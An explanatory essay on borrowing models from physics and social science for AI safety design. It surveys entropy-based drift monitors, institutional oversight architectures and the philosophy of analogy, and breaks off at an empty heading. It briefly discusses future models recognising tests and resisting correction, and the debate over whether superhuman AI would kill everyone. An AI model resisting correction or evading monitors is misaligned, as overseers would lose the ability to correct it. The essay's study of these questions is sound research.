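# Analogies from physics and social science in the design of safe AI: what they justify and when they cannot be tested

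## What does it mean to borrow a model from another field to make AI safe?

To borrow a model is to take a formal description developed for one kind of system and apply it to another. Scientists have done this for centuries, often with great success. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, often borrow entropy and phase transitions from physics, markets from economics, constitutions from political theory, and layered accident barriers from nuclear engineering. They also tend to draw recommendations from these models, describing an AI system as if it were a gas or a political state and then arguing from that description that engineers should build or supervise the system in a particular way.

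One example comes from thermodynamics, whose second law holds that the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) builds on a proposed "Second Law of Intelligence", which holds that an AI system's behaviour drifts away from its intended goals unless somebody keeps correcting it. If so, a single check before release gives little assurance, so Fadli proposes a monitor that samples a model's answers throughout its use and raises an alert when they start to drift.

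Another model comes from constitutional government. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the separation of powers to groups of AI agents: the agents write the rules for their shared work, ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans act as judges. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes the general case for such designs, "Power must check power", and credits the American founders with the logic.

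### Language models, agents and safety architectures

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Its output is text, produced one fragment at a time. Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares the network's prediction for each next fragment with the fragment that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including text that no developer would want to publish.

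Fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the network further on a smaller and more selective body of material, such as examples of good answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Evans and colleagues liken learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. (That is an analogy too, and it does some of the work in their argument for building institutions instead.)

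An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The software around the model gives it a goal and a list of available actions, carries out the action it selects, returns the result as new input, and repeats. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a routine case in which an agent working for one organisation receives a confidential file. A specialist inside the organisation can do the job safely. A specialist at another organisation would do it better, but the file may leave only after approval. The agent can alter the file, hand it over, ask for approval, or use the internal specialist. A well-behaved model helps, but somebody also has to state the rule clearly, keep a reliable record of who approved what, and stop any transfer that lacks approval.

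Those extra pieces belong to the safety architecture, the arrangement of models, monitors, rules and people meant to keep an AI system safe even if one part fails. In *Institutional AI* (2026), public manifests list what agents may not do, detectors look for violations, controllers impose consequences, and a log records every event and allows no deletions. All of these sit outside the agents' own code. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) divides the work among three layers. Language models propose actions, a fixed policy engine decides on them, and a third layer issues the token an action needs before it can run. The paper's stated reason is that a language model can make things up or lose track of its objective, and no single component should be able to turn such an error into an action. An engineer could accept that reason without any view about constitutions, which leaves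 open how much the political model adds to it.

### Why designers of AI look elsewhere

A structural engineer can load a beam until it breaks, but designers of advanced AI cannot run an equivalent test on the cases that worry them most. Those cases mainly involve systems that do not exist yet, such as AI far more capable than the people supervising it or enormous populations of agents with different owners. Nor can anyone try out the worst failures, because if humans permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they could not repeat the experiment. Developers test current models heavily and learn a good deal from it. But applying those results to a much stronger successor, like borrowing a model from another field, means reasoning from a system that people can examine to one that they cannot.

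Researchers in other fields have used analogies to address the same difficulty. Nobody can experiment on a black hole, so physicists build "dumb holes", in which a fluid flows faster than sound and traps sound much as a black hole traps light. *Models and Theories* (Frigg, 2023), a survey of the philosophy of scientific models, describes how physicists use these devices to look for a sonic version of the radiation that theory predicts for black holes. Archaeologists cannot ask the ancient Moche of Peru why they put odd marks on the necks of their pots, so they studied living Peruvian potters, who mark their pots to find them again in a shared kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, though some archaeologists dispute this.

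Designers of safety architectures are in a similar position when they have to choose a design before evidence about it can exist. They also have a more ordinary reason to borrow, because other fields have already done a lot of work. Evans and colleagues point out that the social and organisational sciences have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and conflict norms affect what groups achieve, and that AI researchers have used almost none of it. They want these tools to become "blueprints" for AI development. That is a strong word, since a scientist who borrows an idea about hierarchy would first want to find out whether it holds for groups of language models.

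### The parts of an analogy

Philosophers call the system a model was developed for the "source" and the system it is applied to the "target". For Fadli, the source is an isolated physical system and the target is a language model; for Ruan and Zhang, the source is a state with divided powers and the target is an economy of agents. Someone who argues by analogy reasons that, because the source and target are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, the target probably has that feature or one like it. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) stresses that the likeness that matters is a shared system of relations, whether or not the related things themselves look alike, and that the inferences people draw from it can still be wrong.

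Frigg adds two conditions that separate an analogy from a mere comparison. The systems must be of different types, and people must understand the source better than the target. A model borrowed from the physics of gases, for example, is useful because physicists know a lot about gases. A researcher who borrows from a field without knowing it well loses most of that advantage.

The standard terms for likeness and difference come from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) called the features that two objects share their positive analogy and the features that only one of them has their negative analogy. Mary Hesse, the philosopher whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern discussion, used these terms together with a third, the neutral analogy, for features that nobody yet knows whether the two systems share. Her example was the earth and the moon. Their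 positive analogy is that both are large, solid, opaque, roughly spherical bodies that spin and receive light from the sun. Their negative analogy is that they differ in size and the moon has no atmosphere or surface water. Whether the moon has a core like the earth's was part of the neutral analogy until researchers found that it does, which made the core part of the positive analogy. Research happens in the neutral analogy, where a claim is still an open question about the target even if it is well established for the source.

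A disanalogy is a known difference between the source of an analogy and its target. Authors sometimes state the disanalogies of their own models, which is good practice but hard to do well. The *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026), another proposal that borrows from thermodynamics, names two. The first is that physical entropy has an exact formula and repeatable experiments to support it, whereas "intelligence entropy" is only an engineering principle. This difference is real and serious. The second is that engineers can hold intelligence entropy down with outside constraints, whereas the physical law is irreversible. This looks more like a similarity, because the physical law concerns isolated systems, and work from outside can lower physical entropy too, as when a refrigerator cools its contents.

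### One equation for wires and pipes

Hesse also distinguished material from formal analogy. Two systems are materially analogous when they share physical or other non-mathematical features, as the earth and the moon do. They are formally analogous when they obey equations of the same form, even if they share nothing else. For example, the same equation describes how a weight swinging on a rope and an electric circuit made of a coil and a capacitor oscillate.

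The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the formal kind with two laws, one for electric current in a wire and one for fluid in a pipe:

$$\Delta v = iR \qquad\qquad \Delta p = \dot{V}k$$

By Ohm's law, the voltage difference $\Delta v$ between the ends of a wire equals the current $i$ times the wire's resistance $R$. By Poiseuille's law, which holds for a viscous fluid in smooth flow, the pressure difference $\Delta p$ between the ends of a pipe equals the volume of fluid that passes per second, $\dot{V}$, times a constant $k$ for that pipe and fluid. Replacing pressure with voltage, flow with current, and $k$ with $R$ turns the second law into the first.

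This lets people move results across. Suppose a plumber joins two pipes end to end. The same flow passes through both, because no fluid leaks out, and the pressure drops add up:

$$\Delta p = \dot{V}k_1 + \dot{V}k_2 = \dot{V}(k_1 + k_2)$$

So the constants of pipes joined end to end add, just as electrical resistances in series do. We can conclude this without a new experiment on joined pipes, provided that both laws hold and the joint adds no appreciable resistance.

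The analogy also has a limit, which the two equations don't show. Halving the radius of a wire raises its resistance fourfold, but halving the radius of a pipe raises $k$ sixteenfold, because fluid drags against the walls in a way that current in an ordinary wire does not. Applying the wire rule to the pipe would therefore underestimate the new $k$ by a factor of four. The shared equation describes how pressure and flow vary together for a given pipe, but we have to find out separately what determines the constant in each system.

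The same law can illustrate three terms used in testing models. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. A prediction is a result that researchers derive from a model without having used that result to build or adjust it. Accommodation is choosing or adjusting a model to fit results that researchers already have. Suppose a wire carries 0.5 amperes at 2 volts. Calculating a resistance of 4 ohms from these readings is accommodation, since any pair of readings would have given some resistance. Researchers can then use that resistance to predict a current of 1.5 amperes at 6 volts. A metal wire at a steady temperature passes this test, but the filament of an old-fashioned light bulb fails it because its resistance rises as it heats.

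Experimenters can avoid presenting an explanation fitted to known results as a prediction by fixing their test in advance, so that they can't quietly pick whichever comparison came out well. Abdullah X, for example, compared ways of governing agents over 5,280 runs and froze the design and analysis plan before the main analysis.

### Suggesting a claim and supporting one

People use analogies either heuristically, to suggest hypotheses worth testing, or as justification, to give reasons for believing a claim or adopting a design.

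The physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave a famous example of the heuristic kind when he sought a mathematical description of electric force. As Frigg recounts, he pictured the lines of force as fine tubes of an imaginary fluid, worked out how the fluid would flow, and applied the equations to electricity. The fluid did not have to exist, since the equations could be tested against the behavior of electric charges. Benjamin Franklin also used an analogy heuristically in 1749, when he listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He noted that pointed metal attracts this fluid and asked whether it would attract lightning too. He thought it probably would, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

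Analogies used to justify a conclusion vary widely in strength. Engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water flow in a suitable system of pipes. The same mathematics describes both problems, so the inference is close to a proof within the limits of the idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Thomas Reid's 1785 argument about the planets as an example at the weak end. Reid argued that because the planets resemble the earth, it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants.

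In practice the two jobs overlap. Nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks spent years searching the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of musical tones. The analogy guided both what they looked for and what they believed. Quantum theory eventually explained atomic spectra quite differently. Worse, a misleading analogy can become established, and researchers can go on producing data that conform to it.

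Work on AI uses analogies in both ways. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) observe that doctors rely on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because clinical trials can show that the drugs are reliable. Machine-learning systems are similarly opaque, so perhaps developers could establish their reliability through a similar process. Ratti and Zuchowski call this a generative analogy, meaning that it yields a research strategy rather than a prediction about machine-learning systems. This is a heuristic use, but they also think the similarity makes the strategy likely to succeed, so the analogy provides a little justification for it too.

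*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explicitly describes using analogy as justification. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It may include reasoning by analogy, which can support the first assurance of a new system before enough test results exist. In the paper's example, a developer infers that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface has changed.

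This hardly counts as an analogy under Frigg's conditions, because both tools are of the same type. That shared type gives the inference some force. Even so, a new interface can change how doctors read a result, and the guidance warns that such analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. A gas and a language model differ in nearly every respect. Thermodynamics can support a conclusion about AI only if someone shows that a specific relation holds in both kinds of system.

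## When does a likeness between two systems support a conclusion about one of them?

Counting similarities does not work as a way to judge an analogy. The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a version of this method in 1843. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is about 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has a settled way to count properties, so the proportion depends on who draws up the list, and that person usually wants the analogy to succeed or to fail. For example, both a language model and a gas have billions of parts, and statistics describe both better than a part-by-part account does. An engineer who wanted to treat the model as a gas could fill a page with such similarities, and a critic could fill another with differences.

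Even an agreed list would contain irrelevant items, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed in 1964 with an example about swans and line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same rules as "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another in colour, the other matches it too, and if it also matches a third, all three match. Congruent segments follow these rules too, so the analogy between the two relations is a formal one. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. Swans flock because of how birds live, which has nothing to do with the shared rules.

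Gentner's idea that a good analogy carries over a whole system of relations improves on simply counting similarities, but it also fails in some cases. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more now than it did then. If a fuller match made a stronger argument, the microbes would be better evidence for life on Mars today than for life there in the past. But cold is an obstacle to life, so this extra similarity weakens the case.

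### What Hesse required

Mary Hesse thought a scientific analogy needs more than a list of likenesses. She required a material analogy, meaning that the source and target share some features people can observe before they have a theory of either, as echoes and reflected light do. She also required that, within the source, the known likenesses be causally connected to the feature someone wants to carry over. An analogy fails, in her view, once researchers discover that the target lacks an essential property of the source. For example, early theorists of heat modelled its flow on that of a fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows.

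These rules exclude the swan argument, but each also excludes some good arguments. Mathematicians often reason by analogy about objects that nobody can observe. Physicists developed the renormalization group, a set of methods for working out how a system behaves at different scales, partly through analogies between the statistical theory of ordinary matter and quantum field theory, which describe physically very different things. Franklin knew of no causal connection between the twelve likenesses he listed and the attraction to pointed metal, yet his argument justified the experiment.

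The rule about essential differences has a subtler problem, which is that whether a difference is essential depends on the inference. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is correct, even though a third dimension seems like an essential difference.

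### A link that could hold in both systems

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends two conditions he set out ten years earlier for an analogy to support a conclusion. The source system must have a clear link between the features the two systems are known to share and the feature being inferred, and there must be no known obstacle to the same kind of link in the target system. The link may be a cause, a proof or a statistical correlation.

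For rectangles, the link is a proof. One version starts from the fact that when several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal. Fixing the perimeter of a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$ fixes $a + b$, and the area is $ab$, so the area is largest when $a = b$. For a box with edges $a$, $b$ and $c$, surface area $S$ and volume $V$, we can write

$$ab + bc + ca = \frac{S}{2} \qquad\qquad (ab)(bc)(ca) = (abc)^2 = V^2$$

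Fixing a box's surface area fixes the sum of the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner, and the product of those areas is the square of the volume. The product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume is a cube. The rule about products holds for three numbers as well as for two, so the argument still works with a third dimension.

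Someone who borrows the separation of powers for AI agents would likewise have to explain why divided powers restrain human officials, perhaps because officials guard their own authority, and then look for reasons agents might lack that trait.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that general conditions can determine when an analogy supports a conclusion. In his view, each analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both systems, which researchers have to establish by investigation. One of his slogans is "All induction is local". Galileo's 1610 argument for mountains on the moon fits this view. Through his telescope he saw points of light just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, much as sunlight on earth reaches mountain tops before valleys. He could infer mountains because light and shadow work the same way in both places, regardless of how many other features the earth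 and moon shared.

Norton complains that elaborate schemes for judging analogies always leave something to intuition, and Bartha agrees that none of them amounts to a logic. But Bartha objects that scientists often don't yet know the common fact when they draw the analogy, because it is what they are trying to find out. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Without a list of all the factors that mattered, he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on animals and then people proved him right.

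Bartha and Norton seem to disagree less once we ask what the analogy is for. Bartha wants to know which conjectures deserve a test, and requiring an explicit link and no known obstacle seems about right for that. A safety engineer who plans to rely on the conclusion before testing it also needs the kind of established fact about the target that Norton asks for.

### Priestley's sphere and the tuning forks

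The English chemist Joseph Priestley called analogy "our best guide in all philosophical investigations", and he had some reason to. In 1769 he suggested that the electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. His evidence was that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, and Newton had shown that there is likewise no gravitational force inside a hollow sphere of uniform density.

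Here too the source contains a proof. Pick any point inside the sphere and imagine a narrow double cone that opens from it in opposite directions and marks out a patch of the wall at each end, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. The area of each patch grows with the square of its distance. If the force weakens as $1/r^n$, the pulls of the two patches are in the ratio

$$\frac{F_1}{F_2} = \frac{r_1^2 / r_1^n}{r_2^2 / r_2^n} = \left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^{2-n}$$

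When $n = 2$ the ratio is 1, so the two pulls cancel, as do those of every other pair of patches. With any other power, the nearer patch pulls too strongly or too weakly, and a force remains everywhere except at the centre. The proof holds whether the wall pulls by its mass or by its charge. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the electrical force directly in 1785 and found the inverse-square law.

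The nineteenth-century comparison of atoms to tuning forks also had a physical basis, since a vibrating string produces overtones at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency. Hydrogen's light must have been encouraging, because three of its four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20:27:32, as if they were high overtones of a single note. But the remaining line falls at 30.24 on the same scale, so it is not an overtone of that note. Nobody at the time knew of a reason why atoms should differ from other vibrating bodies in this way, so the analogy arguably met Bartha's conditions and was worth testing, although it failed the test.

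An entrenched analogy is more likely to shape the data researchers gather if it never fails this clearly. The physicists who searched for overtones had measurements of the lines that didn't fit. But if a safety team thinks of misbehaviour as drift, and so records only how far a model's answers have moved from their starting point, it will have no record of misbehaviour that stays constant.

### Black holes in the laboratory

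Priestley's successors could measure electrical forces, and physicists could eventually explain atoms. Black holes are a harder case because no experiment can reach them. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint heat radiation. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, this radiation would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, so the radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 degrees, would drown it out.

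In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed looking for the same effect in a dumb hole, the fluid device that traps sound. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, go through the mathematics. With a suitable flow, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those for a field near a black hole, and Hawking's calculation goes through for both. The average number of quanta (the smallest units of light or sound) that come out at frequency $\omega$ is

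$$N(\omega) = \frac{1}{e^{2\pi\omega/\kappa} - 1}$$

in units where the signal, light or sound, travels at speed 1. For a black hole, $\kappa$ is the strength of gravity at the horizon, the boundary from which light cannot escape. For a dumb hole, it is how steeply the flow speeds up at the point where it overtakes sound.

In 2016 the physicist Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum fluid. Quanta Magazine (2016) described a mixed reception. Daniele Faccio, who also studies such devices, told the magazine that everybody admired the experiments but many people were asking what they meant.

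Dardashti and colleagues think that experiments of this kind could confirm that real black holes radiate, though they do not base this on the shared equation alone. They acknowledge that Hawking's calculation makes assumptions about black holes. Experimenters can make a fluid satisfy the corresponding assumptions, but their reasons for trusting those assumptions are about fluids. In the worst case, the experiment will produce an effect that never occurs in a black hole.

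The most worrying assumption concerns very short distances. If physicists trace the radiation back to the horizon, its wavelength becomes so short that no existing theory is reliable there. Fluids have a comparable limit, since a fluid stops behaving as a continuous substance at the distance between its molecules. If the radiation still appears in several fluids with different fine structure, perhaps it does not depend on fine structure. Physicists call this independence universality. Dardashti and colleagues argue that good evidence of universality, together with detections in diverse systems, could make laboratory results evidence about black holes. Writing before Steinhauer's result, they thought that experimenters had not yet achieved this.

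Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. To draw a conclusion about black holes from the fluid, we have to assume that the theory behind Hawking's calculation applies to black holes and that unknown physics at very short distances makes no difference to them. But a detection of Hawking radiation was supposed to help establish both assumptions. Crowther and colleagues accept that ordinary experiments generalise from one system to another, as when a study of vortices in one fluid applies to other fluids. The difference is that researchers can examine the other fluids.

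An illustration from Dardashti and colleagues brings out what is at stake. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electrical force have the same form:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F = K\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

Suppose we could experiment on charges $q$ but never on masses $m$. We could correctly infer that gravity weakens with distance as the electrical force does. But we would also observe that like charges repel, and if we inferred that masses repel too, we would be wrong. We couldn't tell from the shared form of the two force laws which of our results carry over to masses.

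In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, joined by Stephan Hartmann, worked the argument out in probabilities. They found that support for Hawking radiation in black holes levels off as the number of different laboratory systems grows, and that even an extraordinarily large range of them would not make it conclusive. A much simpler calculation than theirs gives the idea. Let $p$ be the probability that black holes match the laboratory systems closely enough to radiate if those do, and let $h$ be the probability that black holes radiate if there is no such match. After a flawless series of laboratory results, the probability that black holes radiate is

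$$P = p + (1 - p)h$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $h = 0.5$, this comes to 0.8. More precise measurements of fluids cannot raise it further unless they also give us a reason to raise $p$. In these terms, Crowther and colleagues object that we cannot learn what $p$ is for a black hole by experimenting on a fluid. That is a strong objection to anyone who simply assumes a high value. But the experiments may still count for something, because a person with an independent reason to expect a match could learn from them.

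### What would have to match in future AI

Developers who test current models to learn about much stronger ones must make a similar assumption, that whatever produces a result in current models will also operate in the stronger ones and that no ability gained in the meantime will change the result. Two abilities, recognising a test and resisting correction, cause particular concern. Like very short distances near a black hole, they take the system outside the conditions under which anyone has checked the theory. Borrowing a model from physics or social science requires assuming even more, first that a relation found in gases or governments holds in AI systems at all, and then that it continues to hold as those systems become more capable.

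AI developers have an advantage over the physicists because today's models have a great deal in common with their immediate successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that animal testing may likewise differ from the black-hole case, because researchers already know of many similarities between the animals and people. Developers can use one generation to predict how the next will behave, then check the predictions to build up evidence of how well the generations match. This evidence becomes much weaker when a model could, for the first time, successfully resist correction.

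### Chimpanzees, retrievers and evolution

Public arguments about AI risk seldom state a matching assumption. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a writer and researcher on AI, objected to most of the analogies in use, which likened future AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. He thought writers chose them for effect, and that they gave people the false impression that a definite model of AI behaviour existed. A common one compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why nobody compared it to raising a golden retriever instead. He accepted that an analogy can explain an idea, and can help establish a base rate if someone collects all the relevant cases instead of only the alarming ones.

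Some readers noticed that Barnett then offered his own picture, in which people bring AIs into society, shape them deliberately and make friends with them. It closely resembles a description of children, and it is reassuring for the same reason. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage an evocative picture, not an argument. Other readers thought critics should attack the point a comparison is used to make, rather than the comparison itself. A physics textbook may compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, and nobody minds that fields and strings differ in most ways.

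Bartha's conditions suggest a way to choose between comparing an AI model to a hand-reared chimpanzee and comparing it to a golden retriever. The chimpanzee can be dangerous because it inherits dispositions that a kind upbringing does not remove. Golden retrievers are usually gentle because breeders selected their ancestors for gentleness. Developers also select and adjust models for friendliness, so the retriever is the better analogy unless earlier training leaves dispositions that the later adjustment only hides. Researchers can study whether this happens without relying on either analogy.

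Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticises the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. The three critics founded Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their models and aims to automate work in general. Mechanize would probably lose its market if governments took the book's advice. This commercial interest is a reason to read the critics' arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

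Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring those who reproduced, but it would have been hard to predict from this that humans would enjoy ice cream. They argue that training will likewise give AI systems preferences with no simple relation to what developers intended. Barnett and colleagues deny that training resembles evolution in this way. Natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. They think human learning is a closer comparison. A child who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

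This is the right kind of objection because it identifies a difference that bears on the inference. But it replaces one analogy with another, and critics have disputed both the difference and the new analogy. One reader who answered Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that developers choose a measure of error and a rule for updating a network's numbers, rather than choosing the numbers one by one, and then see what comes out. Both the measure and the rule are simple enough to fit into DNA, which also specifies how a brain learns, so the control may be about equally indirect in the two cases. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, disputes the comparison with upbringing, citing extramarital sex as a case where people do not reliably follow what their culture taught them.

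The essay's title refers to a broader complaint, that the book's theory makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some behaviour of existing systems, which they attribute to "alien drives". In one episode, the chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that antisemitism is distinctly human, and they argue that the whole list of incidents supports a theory of "human drives" instead. S.K. offers a different example, an obsession with spirals that several models have shown but few humans share. It is hard to see how these examples could settle the matter, since neither side specified in advance which behaviour would count as alien, and so either theory can be made to fit almost any incident.

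Another reader of Barnett and colleagues rejected the demand for evidence from current models. This reader argued that if a danger arises only in very capable AI, its absence today is no evidence against it, and a sound logical argument can still give us reason to expect it. S.K. notes that no existing model could live independently of people or take over, so the fact that none has done so is little evidence about the danger. These replies counter the claim that everyday experience with chatbots has already refuted the theory, but they also imply that such experience cannot support it. The argument for doom therefore depends heavily on the analogy and on reasoning about what capable agents would do. A third reader thought the critics had chosen an unnecessarily easy target, because an AI with ordinary but selfish preferences could also be dangerous if it had enough power.

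Barnett and colleagues rely on the history of language models. Companies have released these models, found faults and fixed them, and the models have become far easier to control. This is good evidence about systems that people can correct. Whether it extends to systems that could prevent correction depends on how gradually AI gains that ability, and the two sides disagree about this independently of the analogy with evolution. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate stages, during which people will see problems and have time to adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold that humanity has to cross successfully on the first attempt, with methods that engineers could test beforehand only on weaker systems.

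### The case for borrowing

The most developed defence of borrowing ideas from other fields comes from Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, a research programme on the principles of intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. To learn about AI systems that do not exist yet, researchers can experiment on current models or work out the theory of idealised agents, but both approaches have weaknesses. Ammann wants them to also study intelligent behaviour where it already exists, for example in brains, evolving populations and markets. This assumes that some principles of intelligent behaviour hold whatever the system is made of.

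Ammann takes a test for such comparisons from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who observed that the same equations describe electricity from a nuclear power station and from a windmill. Anyone who wires a house can ignore where the current comes from. By this test, researchers can use an analogy when two systems perform the same function and the details left out don't affect the behaviour being studied. In markets, for example, firms pursue profit, which is only a rough measure of how much good they do their customers, yet markets still provide people with a lot of real value. A researcher might ask what keeps profit and value from diverging completely, and whether something similar could help with an AI system that pursues a rough measure of what its users want. If the comparison fails, researchers may also learn something from where it fails.

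It is hard to object to this use of analogy as a heuristic. Ammann goes a little further in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and recommends suspicion towards any single analogy but more confidence in features on which several converge. That is reasonable unless the analogies all fail for the same reason. Brains, species and markets all have parts that differ from one another and cannot be copied exactly. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of one AI model, so a principle that depends on differences among the parts could hold for all three and still fail for AI.

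## How can a borrowed model fit every result and predict none?

Physicists could give up comparing atoms to tuning forks because one line in hydrogen's spectrum was not where the comparison predicted. Some borrowed models cannot be rejected this way because they produce an unfalsifiable fit, meaning that they would agree with the data whatever the data were. This is easy to mistake for success, since the model matches everything anyone has observed.

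The psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000) that readers learn little from a close fit alone. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely to occur. Critics cited six theories that had won acceptance through good fits, including Kepler's account of the planets. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler counted Kepler as an example of good practice, because his theory clearly ruled out a planet straying from its ellipse.

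### Spare parameters

A parameter is a number in a model that researchers set from data. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, so it can pass through any two points, and only a third point tests it. Physicists credit the mathematician John von Neumann with boasting that four parameters would let him fit an elephant and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) comes close, with a sum of four waves that traces an elephant seen from the front, though its model has eight parameters if we also count those that equal zero.

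Counting parameters doesn't reliably measure flexibility, though. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with one parameter that can fit any data set at all. The trick is easiest to see in decimals. Suppose the data are 37, 52 and 81. Write them in a row after a decimal point to make the single number 0.375281. Its first two digits are the first value. Multiply by 100, drop the whole-number part, and the first two digits of what remains are the second value. Boué does the same in binary and turns the procedure into a smooth formula:

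$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a value's position in the list, $\tau$ sets the precision, and $\alpha$ is the one adjustable number. With suitable choices of $\alpha$, the formula can draw several animals and reproduce a recording of a man saying "Hello world". Fitting a thousand values at eight binary digits each requires an $\alpha$ with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula captures no pattern in the data, so the value it gives after the thousandth is worthless as a prediction.

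A very flexible model can still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly but also does well on new examples. We find out whether a model predicts well by testing it on data we didn't use to build it.

Models expressed in words can have spare parameters too. Someone who describes a group of AI agents as a gas might explain erratic behaviour by a high "temperature" and steady behaviour by a low one. Unless they can measure the temperature separately from the behaviour, it works just like Boué's $\alpha$.

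### Terms that balance the books

Economists who study growth add up the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, and attribute the rest of the rise in output to productivity. The total always matches output growth because they define productivity growth as the remainder, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a measure of our ignorance. This bookkeeping is legitimate, but the perfect match is not evidence for a theory of productivity.

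A borrowed law can contain a remainder that is harder to notice. Suppose somebody proposes that disorder in a system grows by a natural drift $d$, less whatever corrective work $w$ people do:

$$\Delta D = d - w$$

If disorder changes each month by drift minus work, and drift is 5 units, then a rise of 3 means the work must have been 2, and a fall of 1 means it must have been 6. The law fits both results, and would fit any other, until someone measures the work separately, perhaps in hours or training examples. A law of "ethical entropy" for AI would have the same defect if alignment work were defined as whatever amount balanced the equation.

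Sometimes the remainder turns out to be real. In one kind of radioactive decay, electrons came out with less energy than the atoms had lost, and in 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried off the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) mentions this particle, the neutrino, as an example of an ad hoc hypothesis, one that scientists introduce to rescue a theory from a particular difficulty. But the hypothesis also implied that neutrinos should occasionally strike atomic nuclei and leave traces, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected such traces near a nuclear reactor.

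### Words that change after the result

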